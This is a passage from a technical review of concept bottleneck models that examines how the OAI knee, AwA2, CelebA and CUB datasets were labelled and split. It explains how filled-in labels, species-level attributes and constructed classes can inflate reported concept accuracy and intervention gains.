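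The zeros also make the grade easier to predict from the concepts. Every participant with filled-in zeros has a merged grade of 0 at every visit, because a higher grade would have triggered the scoring. If a radiologist had scored Ben's spur, the data would contain another knee with a spur score of 1 and a grade of 0, and the score would be a weaker sign of grade 1. Instead, the label predictor $f$ learns from data in which healthy participants look more uniformly healthy than they were.

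This is an inference from the assessment rule, and Koh and colleagues did not measure the size of the effect. Participants like Ada limit it by contributing low-grade knees with real scores, which is why the concepts fail to separate "most" rather than all knees of grades 0 and 1.

Even if every feature were scored, the concepts and the grade would be closely related, because radiologists use the same features to assign the KLG. Koh and colleagues regard this as a good reason to use concept models in medicine, where experts often define a diagnosis by a standard set of findings. The close relation also means that $f$ mostly has to learn a grading rule written down in 1957, whereas no comparable rule defines a bird species by its wing colour.

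### Results on the knee data

The table gives the average errors that Koh and colleagues report. The grade errors are given with a margin of two standard deviations over repeated training runs. The multitask model predicts the concepts as a side task, but does not use those predictions to compute the grade.

| Model | Error on the grade (RMSE) | Error on the concepts (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.529 |
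| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.527 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.680, read out afterwards by a linear model |
| Multitask network | 0.425 ± 0.010 | not reported |

The sequential and joint models beat the standard network by a small but consistent margin, while the independent model's range overlaps with the standard network's. The multitask network has no bottleneck but gets about two thirds of the improvement, so much of the benefit probably comes from training on the extra labels.

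The concepts are standardised, so always guessing the average would give a concept error of about 1. If the predictions are well scaled, an error of 0.53 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85 between predicted and recorded values. This correlation fits the average of 0.84 in the paper's text better than the "≥ 0.87" in one of its footnotes.

To choose the order of interventions, Koh and colleagues corrected each of the ten concepts alone on the validation set and ranked them by how much each correction improved the predicted grade. They then corrected the concepts in that order on the test x-rays, and the first two corrections reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best. Replacing the small neural network in $f$ with a linear model made interventions less effective, although accuracy before intervention was similar. Koh and colleagues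 could not explain this.

A sequential bottleneck model trained on about 25% of the data did about as well as the standard network trained on all of it.

To suggest why, Koh and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which all the relations are linear. The input has $d$ dimensions and there are $k$ concepts, with noise of variance $\sigma_C^2$ in the concepts and $\sigma_Y^2$ in the target. With many training examples, the error above the unavoidable minimum satisfies

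$$\frac{\text{excess error of the independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}} \le 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2}.$$

With ten concepts and 512 × 512 pixels, $k/d$ is almost zero. If the concepts and the target were equally noisy, the bottleneck would have at most about half the excess error. But the formula assumes random noise, and filling in zeros for a whole group of patients introduces a systematic error.

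### Which results the processing could flatter

The comparison of grade errors is probably the safest. At test time the models see only the X-ray, which two radiologists graded, so the filled-in zeros can affect this comparison only through training. Merging grades makes the task easier for every model, including the standard network. Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026) show in *Knee-xRAI* how much difficulty it removes. Their system, which predicts all five grades, recognised only 42% of grade 1 knees and mistook 35% for grade 0. Merging also removes some noise from the target, because a disagreement between readers over these two grades was not by itself enough to send an X-ray to a third reader.

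The concept error is calculated against the filled-in zeros, which can raise or lower it. A healthy knee with eight zeros is easy to predict, so it lowers the error. A pair like Ada and Ben raises it, because any prediction that is right for one is wrong for the other.

Interventions are the most vulnerable to the filled-in labels. Suppose the model correctly sees Ben's spur and estimates a score of 1. The simulated expert looks up the dataset's value and changes the estimate to 0, which moves the predicted grade towards the right answer. A real radiologist looking at the same x-ray might well have left the estimate at 1. Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, since most of the concept values come from a single reader, though they add that only studies with people could show this. The values for participants like Ben were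 filled in without any reader.

How far this inflates the drop from 0.4 to 0.3 depends on which two concepts came first in the order, and Koh and colleagues do not name them. If they were the two narrowing scores, the zeros did not directly affect the drop, because the OAI scored narrowing for everyone. The ablations of Irfan and colleagues make this order plausible. With the narrowing measurements set to zero, their system recognised 19% of grade 3 knees instead of 76%, and none of the grade 4 knees instead of 88%. But its measurements of spurs and sclerosis were weak, which could explain why they mattered so little. The step from grade 1 to grade 2 also depends mainly on spurs, and more knees lie near that step than near the higher ones. Reporting the intervention results separately for participants with real scores would show how much the zeros inflate the drop.

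The data-efficiency result may look stronger than it is for a different reason. Koh and colleagues drew the 25% at random from the x-rays. Because there are almost nine x-rays per patient, a quarter of them still covers most patients. The full dataset therefore has four times as many images but far less than four times the variety, so the standard network gains less from it than the percentages suggest.

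### What per-image labels change

Despite the zeros, knees of the same grade can have different concept labels. One knee of grade 3 may have narrowing on the inner side and another on the outer side. Correcting a concept therefore gives the model information about that particular knee. It doesn't reveal the grade in the way that correcting concepts in CUB can reveal the species, because majority voting in CUB gives each species a single list of concepts.

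For unscored participants, the knee labels are much like class-level labels, because a rule about the patient's grades gives thousands of x-rays the same eight zeros, whatever each image shows. A cleaner test would follow Tiulpin and Saarakkala and leave out the knees without scores. Their networks, which have no bottleneck, learned the feature scores well from the remaining OAI knees. On x-rays from a separate study of 3,026 people, the networks' agreement with the radiologists, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.79 to 0.84 for spurs and 0.90 to 0.94 for narrowing. Leaving out the unscored knees also keeps grades 0 and 1 separate. But it removes most people with healthy knees, and the healthy knees that remain belong to people with osteoarthritis in the other knee or at another visit.

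### Later use and limited access

Few groups have used the knee data for concept models since 2020. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) used the data to test a method that chooses which concept to ask a person about next. They report accuracy gains of 5 to 10% over other methods after five questions, across OAI, CUB and a set of chest x-rays. Their version of OAI has 40,318 observations instead of the original 36,369, turns the ten concepts into 40 yes-or-no concepts, and treats the grades as separate categories, so readers can't compare their accuracy figures with the RMSE of Koh and colleagues.

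*Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the same 36,369 observations and ten concepts. It presents a way to update a trained model without retraining it after someone removes data or corrects labels. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses OAI in similar experiments, alongside CUB, CelebA and a dataset of skin lesions. Both papers remove one OAI concept at random, and both change one concept label in a random 3% of the examples. Correcting the filled-in zeros would be a more realistic test, because they are wrong in a systematic way. The choice of removed concept probably matters too, since losing a narrowing score should hurt the model far more than losing a sclerosis score.

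Restricted access explains part of the low use. Koh and colleagues were not allowed to publish the OAI data and refer readers to an application form, but they posted runnable versions of their CUB experiments online. *Automatic framework for evaluating osteoarthritic cartilage severity* calls the OAI data publicly available, which is consistent with this if anyone may apply but nobody may share the files. Each group then has to repeat the processing, and small differences in filtering produce different datasets with the same name.

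Irfan and colleagues avoided the application by using a public subset of 8,260 OAI x-rays with their grades. They had to recreate the feature labels, and two orthopaedic specialists reviewed them for 400 to 500 images, but they did not measure how often the two agreed. A model given only the resulting measurements agreed with the radiologists' grades at a kappa of 0.63, weighted to penalise large errors more. Adding the x-ray itself raised it to 0.84. This gap is much wider than any Koh and colleagues found between bottleneck and standard models, probably in part because Koh's group had concept labels for all 21,340 training x-rays. Irfan and colleagues have published their labels, but these cover only a few hundred images, so repeating the 2020 experiments without the filled-in zeros still requires the original OAI files.

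## Animals with Attributes and CelebA: labels set per species, tasks built from attributes

Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) takes its concept labels from a table of facts about 50 animals. Nobody recorded what each image showed, as people did for the bird photographs and many of the knee x-rays. Psychologists collected the ratings behind the table about 25 years before anyone gathered the animal photographs. CelebA has labels for each portrait, but it has no obvious final label for a concept bottleneck model to predict, so researchers build one out of the attributes.

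### A table from psychology

The ratings were originally collected for research on how people reason about categories, for example when they generalise a property from a few mammals to all mammals. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), participants rated whether each of 48 animals had each of 85 features. The slides list 25 features for the elephant. Some describe its body, such as "gray" and "tusks", while others describe its habits or character, such as "smelly", "timid" and "smart".

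The slides credit the table to a 1990 paper by the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues. The Institute of Science and Technology Austria, which hosts the dataset, instead credits a 1991 Osherson paper and a 2006 paper by Charles Kemp and colleagues on its download page (ISTA (2017)). In an article on inductive reasoning, Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009) thank Steven Sloman for sharing his copy of the 1991 data, so the ratings seem to have passed between researchers as a file. The slides have 48 animals and the dataset has 50, and neither source explains the difference.

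Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) brought Osherson's table into computer vision in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*. They used its descriptions to study zero-shot recognition and collected photographs of the 50 animals it covers. ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009) lists 30,475 photographs in this first version.

Those photographs were not publicly available, so *Zero-Shot Learning* replaced them in AwA2 with 37,322 new ones from Flickr, Wikipedia and similar sites, all under licences that allow sharing. The attribute table stayed the same, and ISTA distributes one file for both versions.

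The file has a numeric score for each animal and attribute, reflecting how strongly people associate the two, and a yes-or-no version of the same scores. ISTA's two dataset pages describe the numeric scores but give no rule for converting them to yes or no. The cut-off matters for borderline cases. If "swims" scored 50 for the polar bear, for example, a cut-off of 40 would make it a swimmer and a cut-off of 60 would not, and the resulting label would apply to every photograph of a polar bear in the dataset.

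*Zero-Shot Learning* uses the numeric scores in its experiments because earlier work had found the binary ones weaker. Concept bottleneck models usually use the binary scores, since an intervention needs a clear "present" or "absent". Binary scores don't distinguish a defining trait from one that people only loosely associate with the animal, much as the bird labels don't distinguish a trait found in 60% of a species' photographs from one found in all of them.

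### A polar bear on dry land

If the table has a 1 for "swims" in the polar bear's row, every photograph of a polar bear is labeled "swims", including one of a bear asleep on gravel. That label is wrong if "swims" means "is swimming in this picture", but right for all polar bears if it means "belongs to a kind of animal that swims". Under the second meaning, the photograph matters only because it shows which animal this is.

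The second meaning, that the species generally has the attribute, fits how the labels were made and makes many AwA2 labels more defensible than the bird labels. "Black wing" describes something that should be visible in a photograph, so a bird with a brown wing contradicts it. A sleeping polar bear doesn't contradict "swims" as a general fact about polar bears. But under this meaning, concept accuracy measures whether the model attributes the right facts to the species, and is weak evidence of whether it detects swimming.

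A model could get a high score by recognising the species and copying its row from the table. If $y$ is the true species, $\hat{y}$ the predicted one, and $d(\hat{y}, y)$ the number of the 85 attributes on which their rows differ, this model's concept accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{1}{85}\,\mathbb{E}\left[d(\hat{y}, y)\right].$$

Copying the predicted species' row of attribute labels gets every concept right whenever the species is right. Marcou and colleagues trained a standard network that identified the species in 92.9% of test photographs. If the animals it confuses differ on 15 attributes on average (an assumed figure), copying rows would give a concept accuracy of nearly 99%, although no part of the model is trained to detect water, stripes or any other named attribute. A model that reported only what each photograph showed would score lower, because it would mark "swims" as absent for a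 sleeping bear when the species label marks it as present.

Models can score highly on concepts that the images don't show. Marcou and colleagues measure concept prediction by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it. Chance is 50%. On a reduced version of AwA2 with nine concepts, including "fierce" and "solitary", all their models average at least 99.1%. Each model must therefore reach about 92% or more on every concept. A photograph of one tiger doesn't show whether tigers live alone, so the models must infer "solitary" from signs of what kind of animal it is.

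This inference is legitimate, since a zoologist who recognises a tiger would also conclude that it is solitary. But it reverses the order of a concept bottleneck, because the model has to recognise the animal first. It also limits what a user can do, because someone who can't tell a tiger from a leopard can't judge "solitary" or "timid" from the picture, though they could judge the colour of a bird's wing.

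AwA2 has no labels for which attributes a particular photograph shows, so *VL-Taboo* (2022), a study of models that match images with text, had to approximate them. It kept a species' attribute for a photograph only if the model under test rated the attribute and the image as similar enough, using a cut-off for each model that left about 20 attributes per class on average. Two models can therefore get different lists for the same photograph, and if a model fails to detect stripes, the procedure may drop "stripes" from its list instead of counting a mistake. For the birds, *VL-Taboo* could use the workers' answers and keep those with a certainty of "probably" or "definitely".

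### Splitting by animal or by photograph

In *Zero-Shot Learning*, the model trains on 40 animals and has to recognise photographs of the other ten from their rows in the attribute table. Copying the rows of the training animals doesn't help, because none of the ten is among them. The model has to predict attributes such as "stripes" accurately enough on unfamiliar animals to find the matching row.

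Concept bottleneck models are generally tested on an easier task, naming the animal in new photographs of animals they were trained on. Marcou and colleagues use all 50 animals and what looks like a random 60/20/20 split of the photographs, with 22,393 for training, 7,464 for validation and 7,465 for testing. Their models name the animal in about 92% of test photographs. On the split by animal, the best of the 13 methods in *Zero-Shot Learning* reached 63.8%, and the attribute-based method of Lampert and colleagues reached 46.1%, although both methods had only ten animals to choose between. These methods are much older and the tasks differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much concept models depend on recognising familiar animals. Only the split by animal tests whether the concepts work on animals the model was not trained on.

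Networks pretrained on ImageNet pose a further complication because ImageNet contains some of the same animals. *Zero-Shot Learning* found six of the older split's ten test animals among ImageNet's classes, including the leopard, the hippopotamus and the giant panda. In its tests, the method that scored best on the older split, at 80.7%, scored 54.1% on a newer split without this overlap. ISTA warns users of pretrained features to use only the newer split.

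The warning concerns recognition without training examples, so Marcou and colleagues can include all 50 animals without violating it. But their AwA2 models use fixed features from a network that had already learned to tell many of these animals apart during pretraining on ImageNet. Training then mostly has to match 85 attribute names to distinctions the features already contain. High concept scores are therefore easy to reach, and it is hard to tell how much the concept model contributed to them.

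Class sizes also affect the results. The dataset has 1,645 photographs of horses and 100 of moles. A test set with a fifth of the photographs would have about 330 horses and 20 moles, so a model could miss every mole and lose less than 0.3 percentage points of accuracy over all photographs. *Zero-Shot Learning* instead computes accuracy for each species and averages the results, which gives moles and horses equal weight. On the first version of the dataset, this change alone lowered one method's reported score from 84.7% to 82.0%.

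### CelebA's attributes and the classes built from them

Each of CelebA's 202,599 portraits has its own labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "smiling", "blond hair" and "young", so two pictures of the same person can have different labels. Attributes like "young" and "pale" have no sharp boundary, but the labels don't distinguish doubtful cases from clear ones.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues constructed a classification task from these attributes in four steps.

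1. Rank the 40 attributes by how close each comes to being present in half the portraits, and take the eight most balanced, $a_1, \dots, a_8$.
2. Give the model the labels of the first six as concepts.
3. Read all eight values as one binary number. Its ordinary decimal value, from 0 to 255, is the class.
4. Keep every twelfth portrait, shrink it to 64 × 64 pixels, and divide the remaining 16,900 or so into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

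For example, a portrait might have the following values. The attribute names are only illustrations.

| Attribute | Value | Place value | Contribution | Does the model get this label as a concept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ smiling | 1 | 128 | 128 | Yes |
| $a_2$ male | 0 | 64 | 0 | Yes |
| $a_3$ open mouth | 1 | 32 | 32 | Yes |
| $a_4$ young | 1 | 16 | 16 | Yes |
| $a_5$ bangs | 0 | 8 | 0 | Yes |
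| $a_6$ pale | 0 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| $a_7$ make-up | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| $a_8$ blond | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The contributions add up to 178, which is the portrait's class. If the woman were not wearing make-up, the class would be 176. The number has no meaning apart from the attributes, whereas people use labels like "crow" or "severe arthritis" without thinking of a list of them.

### What happens when the answer contains the concepts

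The six concepts of a portrait form a number $m$ from 0 to 63, and the two withheld attributes form a number $r = 2a_7 + a_8$ from 0 to 3. The class is then simply

$$y = 4m + r.$$

In the example, $m = 44$ and $r = 2$. Anyone who knows the six concepts knows that the class is 176, 177, 178 or 179, but cannot tell which. The best that a classifier can do from the concepts alone is to choose the most common value of $r$ for each $m$, which gives an accuracy of

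$$\sum_{m=0}^{63} \Pr(m)\,\max_r \Pr(r \mid m).$$

If the two withheld attributes were balanced and unrelated to the other six, the ceiling would be 25%. Attributes of faces are often related, so the real ceiling is probably higher. A model that beats it must be getting information about the withheld attributes from the image by some route other than the six remaining attributes. The task is useful because researchers can control exactly which information is missing.

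The formula also affects how to interpret a main result of the concept embedding paper. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that on CelebA their concept embedding model was five points more accurate than a network with no concept labels. They take this as evidence that concept supervision can improve accuracy as well as interpretability. But the six concept labels are six of the eight binary digits of the class label. The standard network has to learn 256 classes from about 11,800 training portraits, an average of about 46 per class, while the concept model is given six of the digits separately, with thousands of examples for each. This very likely helps, but the gain may not carry over to a task whose classes exist independently of its concepts.

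Interventions benefit in the same way, because correcting one concept rules out half of the 256 classes and correcting all six leaves four. Correcting "smiling" therefore supplies one binary digit of the class number, which should improve the prediction of any model that learned the numbering. In the bird dataset, by contrast, correcting wing colour helps because wing colour is related to species in nature, although majority voting makes that relation look much stronger than it is.

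In CelebA, an error in one of the attributes that define the class also changes the class label. Suppose an annotator marks a smiling woman as not smiling. The class number then changes from 178 to 50, whereas a similar mistake about a bird's wing in CUB would leave the species label unchanged. A model that correctly detects the smile is marked wrong on both the concept and the class. As with the filled-in knee scores, a simulated intervention would then replace a correct estimate with an incorrect label.

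The effect grows with the number of attributes in the class. If each of the eight labels were wrong independently with probability $e$, a portrait would have the wrong class with probability $1 - (1-e)^8$. An error rate of 2% per attribute would give 15% of portraits the wrong class, and 5% would give 34%. A model that judged every face perfectly would score only 85% or 66%. These error rates are illustrations, and some real errors are probably systematic. For example, annotators might regularly call a closed-mouth smile "not smiling". A model can learn such an error and would be scored as correct for repeating it.

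The CelebA attributes in this task are nearly balanced, which makes the task convenient but concept accuracy harder to compare across datasets. Always answering "absent" gives a concept accuracy close to 50% on CelebA and about 90% on CUB, so a score of 85% would be well above this baseline on CelebA but below it on CUB.

### Other ways to divide the same faces

*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) uses a much simpler task to test a method for explaining a trained network's decisions. The task uses nine of the 40 attributes and has two classes, smiling women and everyone else, chosen because they are about the same size. The paper keeps the whole dataset, with 162,079 portraits for training and 40,520 for testing, and its network reaches 91.5% on the test portraits.

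The nine attributes include "male" and "smiling", so they determine the class completely. A concept model given the true attributes would score 100% with a single rule, and no information would need to bypass the concepts. In the recipe with 256 classes, the concepts do not fully determine the class. Both tasks are "on CelebA", but 60% accuracy would be poor on the first and impressive on the second.

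A concept model can fail because its concepts lack information or because $f$ can't express the rule that maps them to the label. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* includes a task of each kind. On CelebA the rule is easy, but the concepts lack information because some attributes are withheld. In the other task, the model adds two handwritten digits. The digits are the concepts and they determine the sum, but the relation is too complicated for some of the simple label predictors that the paper tests.

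De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) try to address both problems in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*. They train several formulas for computing the final answer from the concepts, and a selector that chooses a formula based on the input. They report that using several formulas can make up for missing concepts. The CelebA recipe suggests how this could happen. With four formulas, one for each value of $r$, the selector could learn to recognise make-up and blond hair and pick the formula that adds the right number to $4m$. Each formula would use only named concepts, as the design promises, but the choice of formula would encode the two withheld attributes without naming them.

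### The versions called "incomplete"

Researchers also make incomplete tasks by deleting concepts from CUB and AwA2. Marcou and colleagues use one such version of each dataset, following procedures from earlier papers by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues.

CUB-Incomplete keeps seven of the 28 concept groups. The seven are bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, tail pattern, breast colour and wing shape, and together they contain 22 concepts. A user can still correct the breast colour, but the model has no concept for the colour of the wings, back or belly.

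AwA2-Incomplete keeps nine of 85 attributes: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. Nine yes-or-no concepts allow 512 combinations, enough to give each of the 50 animals its own, but some animals share the same combination.

The table gives the task accuracy of Marcou and colleagues' models before any intervention. The first row is a linear classifier that receives the dataset's true concept labels instead of a photograph. The "yes-or-no bottleneck" passes on only zeros and ones, which leaves little room for leakage. The residual model, their own design, adds 20 unnamed variables for information the concepts lack.

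| Model | CUB (112 concepts) | CUB-Incomplete (22) | AwA2 (85) | AwA2-Incomplete (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier given the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Standard network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Yes-or-no bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual model | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

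The word "incomplete" covers two rather different situations. On AwA2-Incomplete, a classifier given the true concepts identifies the animal in 76.2% of photographs, compared with 92.5% for the standard network. The nine concepts therefore lack information that the photographs contain. The concept embedding model beats the classifier by nearly 16 points, so its vectors must carry information about the animal beyond those nine concepts.

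The 22 bird concepts, by contrast, still identify the species in 84.9% of photographs, a higher accuracy than any of the image models reach even on the full dataset. Among species that share a list of concepts, this classifier can get only one right, so its accuracy implies at least about 170 different lists for the 200 species. The missing information therefore doesn't explain by itself why the yes-or-no bottleneck falls from 69.6% to 47.9%. A more likely reason is that the model predicts some concepts wrongly. With 112 concepts, the label predictor can often recover from a few mistakes because the others still point to the right species, but with 22 it has far fewer correct concepts to rely on. When Marcou and colleagues correct all 22 concepts, the residual model's accuracy rises above 90%, which supports this explanation.

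The standard network in the table uses no concepts, yet its accuracy is almost four points lower on CUB-Incomplete than on CUB, which has the same photographs, species and splits. The reason is probably the network's size. Marcou and colleagues give its hidden layer 20 more units than the dataset has concepts, to match their residual model, so deleting concepts shrinks the layer from 132 units on CUB to 42 on CUB-Incomplete. On AwA2, the same change shrinks it from 105 units to 29 but makes little difference to accuracy.

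In an older experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reduced CUB to a random 25% of its individual concepts, which left 28. CUB-Incomplete keeps 25% of the concept groups, which leaves 22 concepts. Drawing individual concepts at random can break up a group. It might keep "black" and drop "brown" from the wing colours, for example, so that a user who sees a brown wing could only mark black as absent.

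Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used the 28 concepts to test how much their concept vectors capture. They trained a model on those concepts alone, then fitted a simple classifier to predict the other 84 from the model's internal vectors. The classifier was right 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a bottleneck with the same number of values but no separate vector for each concept. They conclude that the vectors are more interpretable. Another explanation is that the vectors identify the species more clearly. The other 84 labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so the species alone is enough to predict them. The paper also reports that the vectors for "white wings" group birds of the same type together, which fits this explanation.

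### One name, several datasets

The versions so far differ in almost everything that affects a score.

| Name and source | Photographs used | Final label | Concepts or attributes | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | About 16,900, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 256 combinations of eight attributes | 6 | 70/10/20% |
| CelebA, *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* | 202,599 | Smiling woman or not | 9 | 80/20% |
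| AwA2, *Zero-Shot Learning* | 37,322 | Ten animals not seen in training | 85 numeric scores | 40 animals for training and tuning, 10 for testing |
| AwA2, Marcou and colleagues | 37,322 | 50 animals | 85 yes-or-no labels | 60/20/20% of photographs |
| AwA2-Incomplete, Marcou and colleagues | 37,322 | 50 animals | 9 | Same as their AwA2 |
| CUB, Marcou and colleagues | 11,788 | 200 species | 112 | 4,796/1,198/5,794 photographs |
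| CUB-Incomplete, Marcou and colleagues | 11,788 | 200 species | 22 | Same as their CUB |
| CUB with a random quarter of the concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | 11,788 | 200 species | 28 | Same as Koh and colleagues |

Results on the same dataset aren't necessarily comparable. On full CUB, with the usual concepts and splits, Koh and colleagues' standard network, which uses no concepts, reached 82.5%, while Marcou and colleagues' reached 68.6%. This 14-point gap is several times larger than the two points separating the concept models in Marcou's table. Marcou's group used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with photographs 224 pixels wide, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used 299 pixels. Comparing the residual model's 71.8% with the original 2020 bottleneck model's 80.1% would therefore wrongly suggest that concept models had become less accurate.

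Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems, because every model uses the same photographs and usually a similar network. Comparing results between papers requires at least the concept list, the split, the definition of the final label and the accuracy of a standard network trained under the same conditions. For the incomplete versions, it also requires the accuracy of a classifier given the true concepts, because 68% is close to the limit set by the nine concepts in AwA2-Incomplete but well below the limit for CUB-Incomplete.

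## How class-level labels raise reported concept accuracy

On AwA2, a model that recognises the animal can score almost perfectly on concepts by copying that animal's row of the attribute table. The same shortcut is possible on CUB after majority voting, which gives every image of a species the same concept labels. A model could therefore reach 97% concept accuracy on CUB by detecting features such as black wings or by recognising the bird as a crow. In either case, the score is higher because most concepts are labelled absent.

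### Copying a species' list

Suppose a program looks up the list of whatever species a network names. The network is right on a share $a$ of the photographs, and on those every concept is correct. On the others, the program reports the list of a wrong species, which still matches the true list on some share $m$ of the labels. The concept accuracy is then

$$a + (1 - a)\,m.$$

The concept error is therefore $(1-a)(1-m)$. Dividing any published model's concept error by its species error gives $1-m$, and so shows how similar the confused species would have to be for the lookup to do equally well.

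| Model, with class-level labels | Species error | Concept error | $m$ at which a lookup does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck, Koh and colleagues | 19.9% | 3.1% | 84% |
| Independent bottleneck, Koh and colleagues | 24.0% | 3.4% | 86% |
| Concept bottleneck model, Saralajew and colleagues | 27.4% | 5.2% | 81% |
| Concept embedding model, Saralajew and colleagues | 23.1% | 5.1% | 78% |

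If the joint model of Koh and colleagues got concepts wrong only when it confused two species, the concept lists of those species would have to differ on about 17 of the 112 concepts. That seems plausible, since a network is more likely to mistake a crow for a raven than for a hummingbird.

The calculation shows that a lookup could produce the published scores, but not that the models use one. The way concept errors are spread across photographs could help show whether they do. A lookup with the joint model's figures would make no errors on four photographs in five and about 17 on each of the rest. If the same number of errors fell at random, about 3% of photographs would have none and 46% would have four or more.

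*Now You See Me (CME)* (2020), which extracts concept predictions from an already trained network, reports that at least four concepts were wrong in 25% of the CUB test photographs. That is closer to the lookup pattern, if the method's overall error is similar to the joint model's. But errors can also cluster because a distant or badly lit bird makes many concepts hard to see at once.

Saralajew and colleagues compared the predictions of a concept embedding model with the concept lists of all 200 species. On average, a prediction differed from the closest list on 3.9 of the 112 concepts, and the closest list belonged to the right species for 70.5% of photographs. The crowdworkers' answers are much further from the species lists, differing from the list of the photographed species on about 20 concepts.

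The lookup also changes how to interpret a comparison in the original paper. Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to predict each concept from the internal values of their standard network, which had no concept training. These classifiers had a concept error of 9.3%, about three times that of the bottleneck models, and Koh and colleagues concluded that training on concepts directly helps. But the standard network named the right species for 82.5% of photographs. If its wrong answers were as similar to the right ones as the 84% in the table, looking up the species it named would give a concept error of about 2.7%. That is lower than the error of any of their bottleneck models, even though the system would use concepts only in the lookup table.

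### How many labels are "absent"

Rare concepts also raise accuracy, because a model can match most labels by answering "absent". Koh and colleagues give more weight to rare labels during training and put the imbalance at "about 1:9 on average". The 90% baseline for always answering "absent" comes from this ratio. But the average is over concepts, and an average of ratios can understate how many labels are "present". With just two concepts, one present in half the photographs (1:1) and one in an eighteenth of them (1:17), the average ratio would be 1:9, but about 28% of the labels would be "present", and always answering "absent" would score only 72%. If the published figure is an average of this kind, 90% is an upper limit on the baseline.

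Some CUB concepts are common. *DiConStruct* (2024), which used one attribute from each of the 28 groups, lists how often seven of them occur. The frequencies range from 26% for a black nape to 84% for black eyes, with a bill shorter than the head at 56%. For black eyes, a model would be right more often by always answering "present" than by always answering "absent".

Koh and colleagues also report an F1 score, and together with the concept error it gives a better estimate of the overall share. F1 is

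$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the present concepts that the model finds, $FP$ its false alarms and $FN$ the present concepts it misses. If $e$ is the concept error, $u$ the part of that error that comes from missed concepts, and $q$ the share of labels that are "present", rearranging gives

$$q = u + \frac{F_1\, e}{2(1 - F_1)}.$$

The bottleneck models have an F1 of 0.92 and a concept error of 3.1 to 3.4%. Missed "present" labels could make up anywhere from none to all of that error, so between 18% and 23% of the labels are "present". A model that always predicted "absent" would therefore be about 80% accurate. This estimate is rough because it treats the reported F1, which is an average, as if it were computed over all image-concept pairs at once.

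An experiment by Saralajew and colleagues suggests a similar baseline. They trained a bottleneck model whose concept scores could depend only on the direction of its internal vectors, not their length. The model named the right species for only 3.4% of photographs, yet its concept accuracy was 81.6%. A model can therefore reach a concept accuracy in the low 80s even when its concept scores barely separate one species from another.

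Looking up labels by species also gives higher concept accuracy when few labels are "present", because any two species then share most of their labels. If a fifth of the labels are "present", two species drawn at random agree on at least 68% of all labels on average. A network that named the right species for 80.1% of photographs and guessed a species at random for the rest would then have a concept accuracy of about 94%.

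### What F1 and AUC add

Suppose a species has 20 of the 112 concepts. The table compares four ways of predicting the concepts for one photograph. Jaccard is the number of concepts marked present in both the prediction and the label, divided by the number marked present in at least one of them.

| Prediction | Accuracy | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Absent" for everything | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| Finds 10 of the 20, with 5 false alarms | 87% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
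| List of a wrong species that shares 11 of the 20 | 84% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| List of the right species | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The first three predictions differ by only five points in accuracy, although the first contains no information about the bird. Its F1 and Jaccard scores are zero. AUC, the same measure as the ROC-AUC reported for AwA2, would be 50% for a model that gave every photograph the same score. These measures therefore remove the credit that comes from labels being rare, but not the credit for a lookup, since the list for the right species scores 100% on all of them.

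Researchers who study attribute recognition used measures suited to unbalanced labels before concept bottleneck models became popular. *Recognizing Part Attributes with Insufficient Data* (2019) used average precision, which is higher when a model ranks photographs with the attribute above those without it, because CUB's labels are so unbalanced. In *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023) compared their model's active concepts with the per-image labels for all 312 attributes. The accuracy was 81.0%, but the Jaccard score was only 17.6%, which means that the model and the annotator agreed on fewer than one in five of the attributes that at least one of them marked as present. They call binary accuracy "quite misleading" on labels as sparse as CUB's.

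Accuracy can also make a useful model look bad. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a concept model that looks for signs of pain in sheep's faces. Most of the annotated regions look normal, so a constant answer would be right 86.9% of the time, while the model was right only 80.1%. But the model finds some of the rare signs of pain, so its detection rate averaged over all the states is higher, at 0.563 compared with 0.429 for the constant answer. The paper recommends reporting the detection rate for each concept next to how common the concept is.

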